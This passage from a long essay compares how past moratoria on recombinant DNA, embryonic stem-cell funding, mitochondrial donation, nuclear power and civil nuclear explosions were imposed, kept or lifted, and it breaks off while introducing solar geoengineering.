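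In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object that these bacteria live in the human gut. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions and postponed that part of the work. The enzyme EcoRI soon made splicing much easier, and in July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, calling for a worldwide halt to two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses.

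Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the halt. Both had helped to organise it, but no well-known violation contradicts them. Compliance was easier because few laboratories could do the experiments, and the halt covered only part of the field.

The 1974 moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments went ahead even though scientists already expected large medical and commercial benefits. In May 1974 the New York Times reported that bacteria with spliced genes might make large supplies of insulin for diabetics. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the main technique, signed the letter calling for the moratorium, and Stanford applied for a patent on the technique that November.

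### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the halted recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the argument day by day. The organisers wanted to discuss hazards more than benefits. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the halt, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists might be liable for accidents and that the government would want a say in the rules. This made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

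The next morning they voted overwhelmingly for a sentence that Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, had suggested: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people opposed the final statement.

The halt had lasted seven months. Berg and Singer admit that the conference had little data to judge the risks with, and according to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the technique had no practical application yet. Neither proven benefits nor proven safety can therefore explain the decision. The scientists could agree because they had found a compromise between stopping and carrying on as before. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, and researchers would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

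The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this compromise into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from P1 to P4, and prohibited some experiments. According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), the rules at first applied only to NIH-funded researchers, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

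### The Cambridge moratorium

Harvard's plan for a secure laboratory then alarmed its neighbours in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a report by a group of activist scientists, records that on 7 July 1976 the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments needing P3 or P4 laboratories. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to it, and the council later extended it while a board of residents studied the risks.

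The board heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. In February 1977 the council accepted almost all of the board's recommendations. After his amendment for a complete ban failed, Vellucci voted with everyone else to allow the research.

Cambridge residents faced whatever risk the laboratories posed, and none of them had yet benefited from gene splicing. The review probably persuaded them because the reviewers lived nearby and did not work in the field. It also gave councillors who had voted for the halt a respectable reason to change their minds.

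### Safety data, self-rule and commercial hope

Congress considered much tougher measures in 1977 and 1978. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, counts 12 bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none reached a vote in either chamber. Fredrickson directed NIH, so he had a stake in keeping control of the rules there.

Meanwhile, evidence of safety was accumulating. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, scientists reviewed the evidence on K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used, and found it very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that year that long stretches of noncoding DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot edit out these interruptions, so a bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene would probably not make a working protein from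 it.

NIH published a draft of looser rules for recombinant DNA research in September 1977, but two rounds of hearings and an environmental review kept the old rules in force until January 1979. In 1980 NIH relaxed the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain of E. coli, which about 80 per cent of studies used. It exempted most of that work in July 1981 and revised the guidelines again in April 1982.

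These dates make it unlikely that a successful product caused the change. In September 1978, a year after NIH published its draft, Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria. Eli Lilly, which developed the insulin with Genentech, applied for FDA approval on 14 May 1982, about three weeks after the last of these revisions, and received it on 28 October (Junod 2007). Diabetics already had animal insulin, so they had little reason to campaign for faster research.

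The hope of profit is harder to rule out, since it was present from the beginning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* argues that commercial ambitions helped loosen the guidelines, and describes how companies and universities worked around them while they lasted. Because the strictest rules covered genes taken from animals, Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals. A rival team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified and later destroyed the resulting bacteria. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

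Some critics doubt the safety evidence. Grist quotes a transcript, used by the historian Susan Wright, in which scientists planning the risk tests discussed how the results would look. One called the problem "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright has a point about how they chose the tests, but researchers have since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health after twenty years.

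Safety data probably mattered most to the loosening of the rules after 1977, because NIH could not easily have defended the changes without data. Scientists' self-regulation mattered more in 1975, when there were hardly any data. It also affected the later changes, because the rules were guidelines that NIH could revise every few months as evidence arrived. If Congress had passed one of the 12 bills, scientists might have needed another act to loosen the rules, as European plant breeders did for gene-edited crops. Hope of commercial gain gave scientists and universities another reason to resist legislation, but there is less evidence that it determined the content of the rules.

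### The limit on stem-cell funding

The main objection to embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any kind of cell in the body, was always moral rather than about safety. A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Scientists take them from an embryo a few days old, usually one left over from fertility treatment, and grow them into a "line" that can keep dividing for years. Taking the cells destroys the embryo, which many religious conservatives regard as killing a human being, and more laboratory data could not settle that disagreement.

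On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that federal money could pay for research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. Officials thought there were more than 60, but only 21 proved usable. Privately funded work remained legal. Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist whose two children had type 1 diabetes, used private money to create 17 new lines by 2004. The limit slowed the research without stopping it, so supporters could keep pointing to some progress.

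Patients led the campaign against the limit. Christopher Reeve, an actor who had been paralysed in a riding accident, and Michael J. Fox, an actor with Parkinson's disease, lobbied for the research. So did Nancy Reagan, whose husband, the former president, had Alzheimer's. Many researchers thought stem cells were unlikely to help with Alzheimer's, but that did little to weaken her appeal. All of these campaigners were lobbying for treatments that had been predicted but did not yet exist.

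In November 2004 Californians voted on Proposition 71, a plan to borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research over ten years. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had type 1 diabetes, led the campaign, which greatly outspent its opponents. The measure passed with 59 per cent of the vote, although no patient had yet received a treatment made from embryonic stem cells.

That is strong evidence that a promise can win votes, but California was a favourable place to make one. Its voters were more liberal than most Americans, its universities and biotechnology companies stood to receive the money, and borrowing put off most of the cost. In 2007 New Jersey's voters rejected a similar plan to borrow $450 million.

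The promised benefits also won support in Congress. In 2006 both chambers passed a bill to fund research on newer stem cell lines, with many Republicans in favour, but Bush vetoed it. The same happened in 2007. Both main candidates for president in 2008 had voted for these bills as senators, so whoever won was likely to lift the limit. Barack Obama did so on 9 March 2009.

Obama lifted Bush's limit on funding for embryonic stem cell research even though Yamanaka's stem cells made from skin were available as a substitute, perhaps because scientists still wanted embryonic cells for comparison and Obama had already promised to act. Congress kept its 1996 funding ban, so federal money can pay for studying a new cell line but still not for creating one.

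### What the promised cures have delivered

The FDA did not clear the first trial of a treatment made from embryonic stem cells until January 2009, and the first patient, who had a spinal injury, received the cells in October 2010. Geron, the company running the trial, abandoned it a year later to save money. When Californians voted on another 5.5 billion dollars in 2020, the measure passed with only about 51 per cent of the vote. Some voters may have tired of waiting for cures, though the pandemic had also damaged the state's economy.

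The best results so far are in type 1 diabetes. Vertex, an American drug company, makes a treatment called zimislecel by turning stem cells into the insulin-producing cells that people with the disease have lost. *Stem Cell-Derived, Fully Differentiated Islets for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that 10 of 12 participants no longer needed insulin injections a year after a single infusion. None of the 12 had a severe episode of low blood sugar. Patients must take drugs that suppress the immune system, which raise their risk of infection, so switching would be unwise for many people who manage well on injections. The treatment grew out of Melton's research, which continued under Bush's limit with private money.

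Trials in Parkinson's disease are at an earlier stage. Surgeons place immature nerve cells in the brain that are meant to replace the cells that make dopamine, a chemical needed to control movement. *Phase I trial of hES cell-derived dopaminergic neurons for Parkinson's disease* (2025) describes one of these trials. The European STEM-PD trial treated eight people, and the University of Cambridge announced in *First in-human clinical trial results show feasibility of new Parkinson cell therapy* (2026) that the method was feasible. Neither study was large enough to show how well the cells work, and Parkinson's patients often improve after a placebo.

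Malin Parmar, who presented the STEM-PD results, said regenerative medicine was "moving beyond proof-of-concept", according to ISSCR (2026), the international society for stem-cell researchers. If she is right, the proof came about 16 years after Obama lifted the limit. Patients were right that the cells could become treatments, but the campaign had encouraged voters to expect those treatments much sooner.

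### How mitochondrial donation works

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. They carry 37 genes of their own, which a child inherits only from its mother. Faults in these genes can damage the heart, brain and muscles, and some affected babies die within days.

British doctors use a method called pronuclear transfer. They fertilise an egg from the mother and another from a donor. Before the parents' DNA merges, it sits in two small packets called pronuclei. The doctors remove the pronuclei from the donor's egg and replace them with those from the mother's egg. The child gets nearly all its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria almost entirely from the donor. A daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so many critics count the treatment as heritable modification.

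Many women at risk of passing on faulty mitochondria have alternatives to mitochondrial donation. They can use a donor's whole egg if they accept having no genetic link to the child. Women with some healthy mitochondria can have their embryos tested and choose one with few faulty mitochondria. According to BioNews' *Mitochondrial donation*, experts recommended the new method only for women whose eggs all had high levels of faulty mitochondria or no healthy ones.

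### Britain's law and its results

British law had barred clinics from using genetically altered embryos in treatment since 1990. In 2008 Parliament allowed ministers to make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease if both houses later approved it. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, then asked an expert panel to review the evidence three times before the vote. The panel, which had evidence only from laboratory embryos and animals, found no sign that the methods were unsafe but asked for more experiments.

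BioNews' *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* lists Genetic Alliance UK, the research funder Wellcome and the Lily Foundation, a charity for families with mitochondrial disease, among the groups that campaigned for a legal exception to allow the treatment. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the exception by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Britain became the first country to explicitly legalise the treatment.

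Clinics still needed a licence to offer mitochondrial donation after it was legalised. The HFEA consulted its panel again before accepting applications, licensed a single clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and approved the first patients in 2018. It considers each patient separately and agrees only if the family has no other option. It had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025 (HFEA, 2025).

The Newcastle team published its results that month, ten years after the vote. Of the 22 women who began pronuclear transfer, seven had given birth to eight babies, and another was pregnant, according to Scientific American. Newcastle Hospitals said none of the children showed signs of mitochondrial disease. Some had inherited faulty mitochondria from their mothers, at levels of up to about 16 per cent, well below the level that usually causes illness.

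Biopolitical Times' *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*, published by a group that opposes heritable editing, notes that the oldest child was just over two. The group also complained about secrecy because the public first learned of any births from a newspaper in 2023. The results are encouraging, but eight young children cannot show whether faulty mitochondria will increase with age.

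Parliament acted on laboratory evidence and the testimony of families. Its caution probably helped the exception last, because one clinic treating a few dozen women gave opponents little to campaign against.

### Countries that still bar it

Germany prohibits egg donation, so its clinics could not offer the treatment even if lawmakers accepted the change to inherited DNA. Nearly 30 European countries have ratified the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a treaty that forbids medical procedures meant to alter the genes of a patient's descendants. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers mitochondrial DNA. Britain never signed the treaty, so its ministers did not face this obstacle.

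Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022, following Britain's example, before Newcastle had reported any births. As in Britain, legalisation came long before treatment. In July 2025 the Australian team was still waiting for a licence to train its embryologists, according to Lab Online's *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation*.

The United States started earlier than either country. In the late 1990s some American clinics injected material from donor eggs, including mitochondria, into the eggs of infertile women. Healthy children were born, but the FDA told clinics in 2001 that they needed its permission, and the practice stopped. In 2016 a team led by a New York doctor treated a Jordanian couple who had already lost two children to mitochondrial disease. The team did this in Mexico, where no law clearly prevented it, and announced the birth of a boy.

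### Conditions the three cases share

Supporters of all three technologies could point to people with a known illness. Families with mitochondrial disease and celebrities with Parkinson's or spinal injuries did much of the campaigning themselves, but in the gene-splicing dispute, diabetics were mainly an example that scientists used.

Lawmakers could also leave the details to an agency that most of them trusted, such as NIH or the HFEA. Cambridge's councillors did not trust NIH's rules enough, so they created their own board. Delegating these decisions made it easier to end a halt, because politicians did not have to judge the risks themselves or promise that nothing would go wrong.

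All three decisions kept some restrictions on researchers. Scientists splicing genes had to work in secure laboratories, Obama's order left in place the ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and Britain continued to prohibit every other heritable genetic change. An opponent could accept these narrow exceptions without accepting everything that might follow.

Competition from other jurisdictions also added pressure to lift moratoria. American gene splicers worried that towns with strict rules would lose researchers, and supporters of stem-cell research warned that scientists would leave for Britain or Singapore. California then became a competitor for stem-cell researchers within the United States. The pressure was weaker for mitochondrial donation because no country had legalised it before Britain, although American laboratories were working on similar methods.

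Three chosen cases cannot establish a rule, especially since all three halts ended. The same conditions might be just as common among halts still in force. American families with mitochondrial disease are as easy to identify as British ones, the FDA is an experienced regulator, and an exception for these families could be equally narrow. Yet eleven months after doctors in Newcastle reported healthy children, the House of Representatives kept the rider that blocks trials of mitochondrial donation in its latest spending bill.

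## Nuclear power and civil nuclear explosions

The healthy children born in Newcastle after mitochondrial donation did not change American law, but few voters have heard of the procedure. Nuclear power offers a larger and more visible benefit. France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors since the 1980s, yet Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and 2011, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Success abroad does not necessarily undo a ban quickly. Italy's lasted almost four decades, partly because the country could buy electricity from French reactors.

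### How Italy and Germany gave up working reactors

Both countries closed plants that were already running, and so gave up a benefit they already had. Italy gave up less, because its four plants never supplied more than about 5 per cent of its electricity. After the Chernobyl accident spread radioactive dust across Europe in April 1986, Italian campaigners collected signatures for a referendum. The three nuclear questions on the ballot in November 1987 concerned how the state chose sites, paid host towns and took part in projects abroad, and none proposed a ban. Large majorities took the anti-nuclear side on all three, and politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power itself. The last two plants closed in 1990, according to *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) from World Nuclear News, an outlet run by the industry's trade association.

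Silvio Berlusconi's government was planning new reactors in Italy when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011. The government declared a moratorium of at least a year, but a referendum went ahead that June and 94 per cent of voters rejected new reactors. Turnout had to pass 50 per cent for the result to count, and it reached about 55 per cent. A question on the same ballot about Berlusconi's protection from criminal trials probably raised turnout, since it gave his opponents another reason to vote.

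Germany had more to lose, since nuclear power supplied about a quarter of its electricity before 2011 (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, 2020). Protests against reactors began in the 1970s and helped create the Green party, which joined the Social Democrats in national government in 1998. That government banned new reactors and negotiated a gradual shutdown of existing ones. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s.

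Within days of the Fukushima accident, Merkel suspended the extension for three months and took the oldest reactors offline. About 250,000 people joined protests, and two weeks after the accident the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that Merkel's party had governed for 58 years. That summer, parliament voted overwhelmingly to close every reactor by 2022. The moratorium, which Barnett cited as a pause that became permanent, mostly restored a phase-out that Germany had adopted a decade earlier.

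The four companies that owned the reactors had as much reason to fight the closures as any firm in Wilson's scheme. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the closures cut nuclear plants' operating profits by $1.6 billion a year. But the companies also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more after the reactors closed, and a tax on nuclear fuel would have taken much of the profit from longer reactor lives. They still sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. Mokyr thought such compensation was rare because losers are hard to identify, but these four companies were easy to identify.

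Italy and Germany could replace their reactors with fossil fuels, imports and, later, wind and solar power. Germany remained a net exporter of electricity from 2010 to 2017, so its voters saw no shortage. France had no comparable alternative. It had little coal or gas of its own, and after the 1973 oil crisis it built reactors so quickly that they supplied about three quarters of its electricity by 2011. Its parliament voted in 2015 to reduce that share to half by 2025, but the government postponed the target and parliament dropped it in 2023.

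### What the exit cost Germany

To estimate the cost, Jarvis and colleagues modelled how German power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They trained a computer model on about 4.5 million hourly records of how much each plant produced, along with demand, weather, fuel prices and the availability of other plants. They ran the model once under actual conditions and once assuming that the closed reactors had kept running at about 80 per cent of capacity, subtracting that output from the demand that other plants had to meet. They took the difference between the runs as the effect of the closures.

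From 2011 to 2017, nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38 per cent, lower than it would otherwise have been. Hard coal replaced just over half of the lost output, and imports and gas replaced much of the rest. The study estimates the total cost at about $12 billion a year. This includes $8.7 billion for more than 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, at $7.9 million per life, and $1.8 billion for climate damage.

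The death toll is uncertain. The figure of 1,100 is based on the pollution that plants reported and earlier studies of the harm it does. Jarvis and colleagues also made an estimate using readings from monitoring stations near the plants, which gave a cost of $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths. They prefer the higher figure because the second method counted only people living within 20 kilometres and covered fewer pollutants. The final version of the study, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, published in a journal in 2022, gives a range of €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Its data end in 2019, before the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

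Closing reactors also removed the risk of an accident. One estimate puts the cost of Fukushima at $330–750 billion over forty years. Even at $750 billion, the ten reactors closed by 2017 would have needed to have such an accident about once every 62 years for the risk to match the closures' estimated cost of $12 billion a year. At the bottom of the published range for the closures' cost, they would have needed one every 200 years or so. Before the closures, the world had seen two accidents on that scale in roughly 14,000 reactor-years, which implies one every 700 years for ten reactors. An accident in a country as crowded as Germany might cost more than Fukushima, but it would have to cost several times more for the risk to outweigh the cost of the closures.

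Voters had little chance of noticing these losses. In the model, wholesale electricity prices rose by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or about $6 a year for a household that uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. The deaths amount to about one German in 75,000 each year, and no family could know that a relative had died because of the policy. *Out of phase* (2022), by Deschenes, who co-wrote the study, cites a 2015 survey in which 81 per cent of Germans supported the exit. Deschenes suggests that people remember their fear after Chernobyl, whereas deaths are hard to trace to a particular coal plant.

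Opinion changed when gas became scarce in 2022. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59 per cent of Germans thought the exit was wrong. The government had kept the last three reactors running three and a half months past the deadline, but it still closed them that month. The operators had expected to close and had already let staff and fuel supplies run down, and they have since been dismantling the plants. A later government that wanted the reactors back would have to rebuild them, which makes the ban harder to reverse than a law alone would.

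### The United States stopped building without a ban

Congress never banned nuclear power, although a few states restricted it. In 1976 California barred new plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. In 1973 federal officials forecast that reactors would produce 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, blamed regulators for making new plants too expensive to build.

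There is good evidence that regulation raised costs. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, regulators required changes to half-built plants, and crews had to tear out finished work. But orders had begun to decline earlier. The 1973 oil crisis slowed the growth in electricity use, leaving utilities with more plants planned than they needed, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after that year.

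High interest rates made delays much more expensive. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over six years and borrows at 5 per cent, interest adds about 16 per cent to the bill. If construction takes twelve years and the rate is 12 per cent, as it could be around 1980, interest more than doubles the bill. Because a delay that regulators caused cost far more when rates were high, it is hard to divide the blame between regulators and lenders.

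Poor construction management also raised costs. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in the cost of building American reactors between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. However, some of the supervision existed to prove that the work met safety rules, so regulation contributed to the soft costs too.

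The years after 2007 provide the clearest evidence that regulation alone did not stop the American nuclear industry from growing. Utilities applied to build about two dozen reactors, and regulators licensed several that nobody built, because hydraulic fracturing had made natural gas cheap and demand for electricity had stopped growing. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original budget. By then, poor prospects for profit were a bigger obstacle than getting permission. The American case shows that a valuable industry can stop growing for decades under heavy regulation, but it is weak evidence that a legislature could have banned the industry outright.

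### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have recently turned back towards nuclear power, though some have only begun to.

| Country | Earlier restriction | Change in 2025 or 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | A 2003 law to end nuclear power by 2025 | Parliament repealed it in May 2025 | Five of seven reactors have closed |
| Denmark | A 1985 decision by parliament to plan without nuclear power | The government ordered a study of small reactors in May 2025 | The study did not itself lift the restriction |
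| Italy | The referendums of 1987 and 2011 | Parliament approved a return in September 2026 | No company has permission to build |
| Switzerland | A ban on new plants that voters approved in 2017 | Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift it | Voters decide in February 2027 |
| Taiwan | A phase-out that closed the last reactor in May 2025 | Parliament allowed longer licences in May 2025, and voters rejected the phase-out in November 2026 | No reactor has restarted |

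Italy's Senate voted 81 to 51 for the new law, which gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). The government wants small modular reactors, which would be partly assembled in factories. Industry estimates suggest one 300-megawatt unit would cost €3–6 billion, or €10,000–20,000 per kilowatt, before grid connection. Michele Governatori, an adviser at the climate think tank ECCO, expects the new rules to expose how few private investors are interested.

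The Swiss parliament decided to lift the ban on new nuclear plants in response to a popular initiative against blackouts, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a vote and handed in more than 131,800, Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) reports. The Greens, Social Democrats, Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre party oppose lifting the ban, while the Swiss People's Party, the Radical-Liberals and business representatives support it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*.

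Taiwan's nuclear phase-out was largely the project of one party, the Democratic Progressive Party. The Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) traces the party's opposition to nuclear power to its founding in 1986. Its rival, the Kuomintang, had built all six of the island's working reactors. Voters struck the 2025 deadline out of the law in a 2018 referendum, but the government let the reactors' 40-year licences expire. In an August 2025 referendum, about 74 per cent of those who voted wanted to restart the Maanshan plant if it was safe. The referendum failed because turnout was under 30 per cent and passage required yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters.

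The Kuomintang succeeded with a broader question on 28 November 2026, when local elections brought more people to the polls. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reports turnout of 62.79 per cent and a yes vote well above the 5 million required. The yes share fell to about 62 per cent, so the change in timing helped the repeal more than any gain in support did. The result sets no restart date, but Maanshan could run again in two years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan votes to reopen door to nuclear power use*. Regulators had already finished reviewing the state power company's restart plan in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026).

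Energy prices and fear of losing fuel supplies probably explain the timing best. Belgium's government, which included Greens, decided to keep two reactors open in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Italy's parliament first urged a return to nuclear power in May 2023, after a winter of very expensive gas. *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026) reports that a surge in world fuel prices had added more than NT$70 billion (about US$2.15 billion) to the gas costs of Taiwan's state power company by the end of August 2026. Business groups asked the government to speed up the nuclear restart. Gas had been an important substitute for nuclear power, so giving up reactors became more costly once gas was expensive or hard to get.

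Climate change gave politicians a respectable reason to change their minds, but it cannot explain the timing. European governments already had climate targets in 2011, and Germany treated its nuclear exit as part of a plan to cut emissions. Data centres became a consideration even later. Italy's government mentions them as a source of future demand, along with electric cars and heating. They have mattered more in the United States, where Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reopened reactor at Three Mile Island.

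Memory of Chernobyl may also have faded. In a June 2026 survey that Zampano cites, about 55 per cent of Italians supported new types of nuclear plant, and support was strongest among people too young to remember the accident. This fits the view that accidents can sustain a restriction for decades, and suggests that the effect lasts about a generation unless another accident renews it.

Overall, nuclear power counts against the proof view. Italians could see for 39 years that French reactors worked, and they bought the electricity without repealing their own ban. Trade let Italy refuse a technology at home and still get some of its benefits, as Europe did by importing soy for its livestock farmers. But nuclear power is weaker evidence against the impossibility view than it first appears, because new reactors have been so expensive in Europe and America that few companies wanted to build them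 even where it was legal. France's newest, at Flamanville, connected to the grid twelve years late. A country loses little by banning a plant that nobody would finance. Germany's closure of paid-for, working reactors is stronger evidence that a government can give up a benefit it already has, though Germany had coal to burn instead.

### Digging with nuclear explosions

Governments also once planned to use nuclear bombs for construction and mining. The American programme, Project Plowshare, began in 1957. A nuclear charge buried near the surface would throw the earth aside and leave a crater, and a row of charges fired together would dig a canal. To free gas from dense rock, engineers would fire a charge a kilometre or more underground. The explosion would create a cavity, its roof would fall in, and gas would flow through the broken rock to a well.

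The promised savings were large because the price of a nuclear charge rises much more slowly than its power. In the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission quoted $350,000 for a charge equal to 10,000 tons of TNT and $600,000 for one equal to 2 million tons, which cut the price per ton from $35 to 30 cents. Supporters proposed blasting a harbour in Alaska and a second canal across Central America, and hoped that using explosions to release natural gas could roughly double US gas reserves. Diplomats took the promise seriously enough to write into the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 that countries giving up nuclear weapons would share in the benefits of peaceful explosions.

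The Sedan test in Nevada in 1962 moved about 12 million tons of earth, left a crater nearly 400 metres wide and sent radioactive dust across several states. Iñupiat villagers and biologists opposed a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosives, and the Atomic Energy Commission shelved it that year. The 1963 treaty that banned tests above ground also barred any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which would have been hard to avoid in digging a canal. In 1970 a federal commission recommended conventional digging for any new canal.

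Gas was a better prospect because the charges stayed deep underground. Between 1967 and 1973 the programme fired charges at three sites in New Mexico and Colorado. Gas flowed, but it was slightly radioactive, and no company could sell it to households. In 1974 Coloradans changed their state constitution to require a statewide vote before any further nuclear explosion. The federal programme ran out of money a few years later, after 27 tests. Opposition and poor results both contributed, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

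The Soviet Union went much further, setting off more than 120 civil nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988. Some were useful. In 1966, engineers in Uzbekistan used a nuclear charge to pinch shut a gas well that had burned for almost three years, and the fire went out in under a minute. Other explosions made storage caverns, increased the flow of oil or sent shock waves through the ground to map its layers. But an attempt to start a canal in northern Russia left only a radioactive lake. The Soviet programme outlasted the American one by fifteen years, perhaps because the state was both customer and regulator, and villagers could not vote or sue.

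### How the test-ban treaty barred civil explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China was the last country to insist on an exception for these. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the negotiations, quotes China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, arguing that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not "abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". China had no programme of peaceful explosions to protect, so its argument rested entirely on promised benefits.

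Most other governments objected that a nuclear device for digging a canal is also a bomb. India had shown the difficulty in 1974, when it called its first nuclear explosion peaceful. China proposed letting only the five recognised nuclear powers carry out civil explosions, under international supervision. India responded with an amendment to include any country that had already carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion, which would have added India. Iran suggested allowing an explosion if four fifths of the treaty's members approved. Several delegations liked this idea until campaigners warned that weapons laboratories could use it as an excuse to keep designing nuclear devices.

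In June 1996, China offered to accept a temporary, regularly reviewed ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. Canada had told the Conference on Disarmament, where the talks took place, that it rejected the concept of such explosions entirely, but it helped China draft a compromise. Under Article VIII, any member can ask a review conference to consider allowing underground civil explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it must recommend an amendment that rules out any military benefit. A separate conference must then adopt the amendment, also by consensus, so one government can stop the process at either stage.

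China could say that it had kept the option open, and everyone else could be confident that nobody would ever use it. The American government's commentary on the clause, *Article VIII*, which is on the Federation of American Scientists' website, adds that the United States foresees no way to prevent civil nuclear explosions from having military benefits. Johnson thinks China had by then staked too much prestige on these explosions to give them up without some concession. An exception that a single opponent can block can therefore win a reluctant country's signature while conceding little in practice.

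The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force. It must be ratified by 44 named countries with nuclear technology, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The review clause is not operating either, because the first review conference is due ten years after the treaty takes effect. Countries that have signed are still expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but this duty is weaker than the obligations of full membership, and it does not cover India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed.

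Several other things discourage civil explosions. The 1963 treaty still rules out most nuclear digging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nearly all countries from owning any kind of nuclear explosive. An explosion would also be hard to hide. In 2006, when the test-ban treaty's monitoring network was only 60 per cent complete, about 20 of its stations detected a small North Korean test. A government that announced a civil explosion would face the same suspicion as one that tested a weapon.

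Weak demand probably matters at least as much as any of these rules. Hydraulic fracturing now frees gas from dense rock without making the gas radioactive, including in the part of Colorado where Plowshare tried to do it with nuclear explosives. Excavators can dig canals without forcing whole towns to evacuate. If a major power resumed testing weapons, the treaty might lose much of its authority, but mining companies would still have little reason to ask for a nuclear explosive.

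## Technologies banned before they had users

Mining companies had mostly lost interest in nuclear explosives by the time governments negotiated the test-ban treaty. Legislatures have also banned technologies that hardly anyone has had a chance to use. Collingridge thought a technology is easiest to control at this stage, before any group depends on it. If he was right, a promised benefit should be only a small obstacle to an early ban.

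Recent disputes over three technologies provide evidence. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of natural ones. Cultivated meat is animal tissue that companies grow in tanks, and it is the only one of the three that shoppers or diners have bought.

### How reflecting sunlight would cool the planet

The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre on average. Reflecting another 1 per cent back into space would remove about 3.4 watts per square metre, most of the extra heat that doubling carbon dioxide would trap. The best-studied method is to release fine particles in the stratosphere, higher than most airliners fly. Volcanoes sometimes do the same. Hester and Segall (2026) say in *The Case Against Blanket Bans* that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by roughly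 half a degree for about two years.

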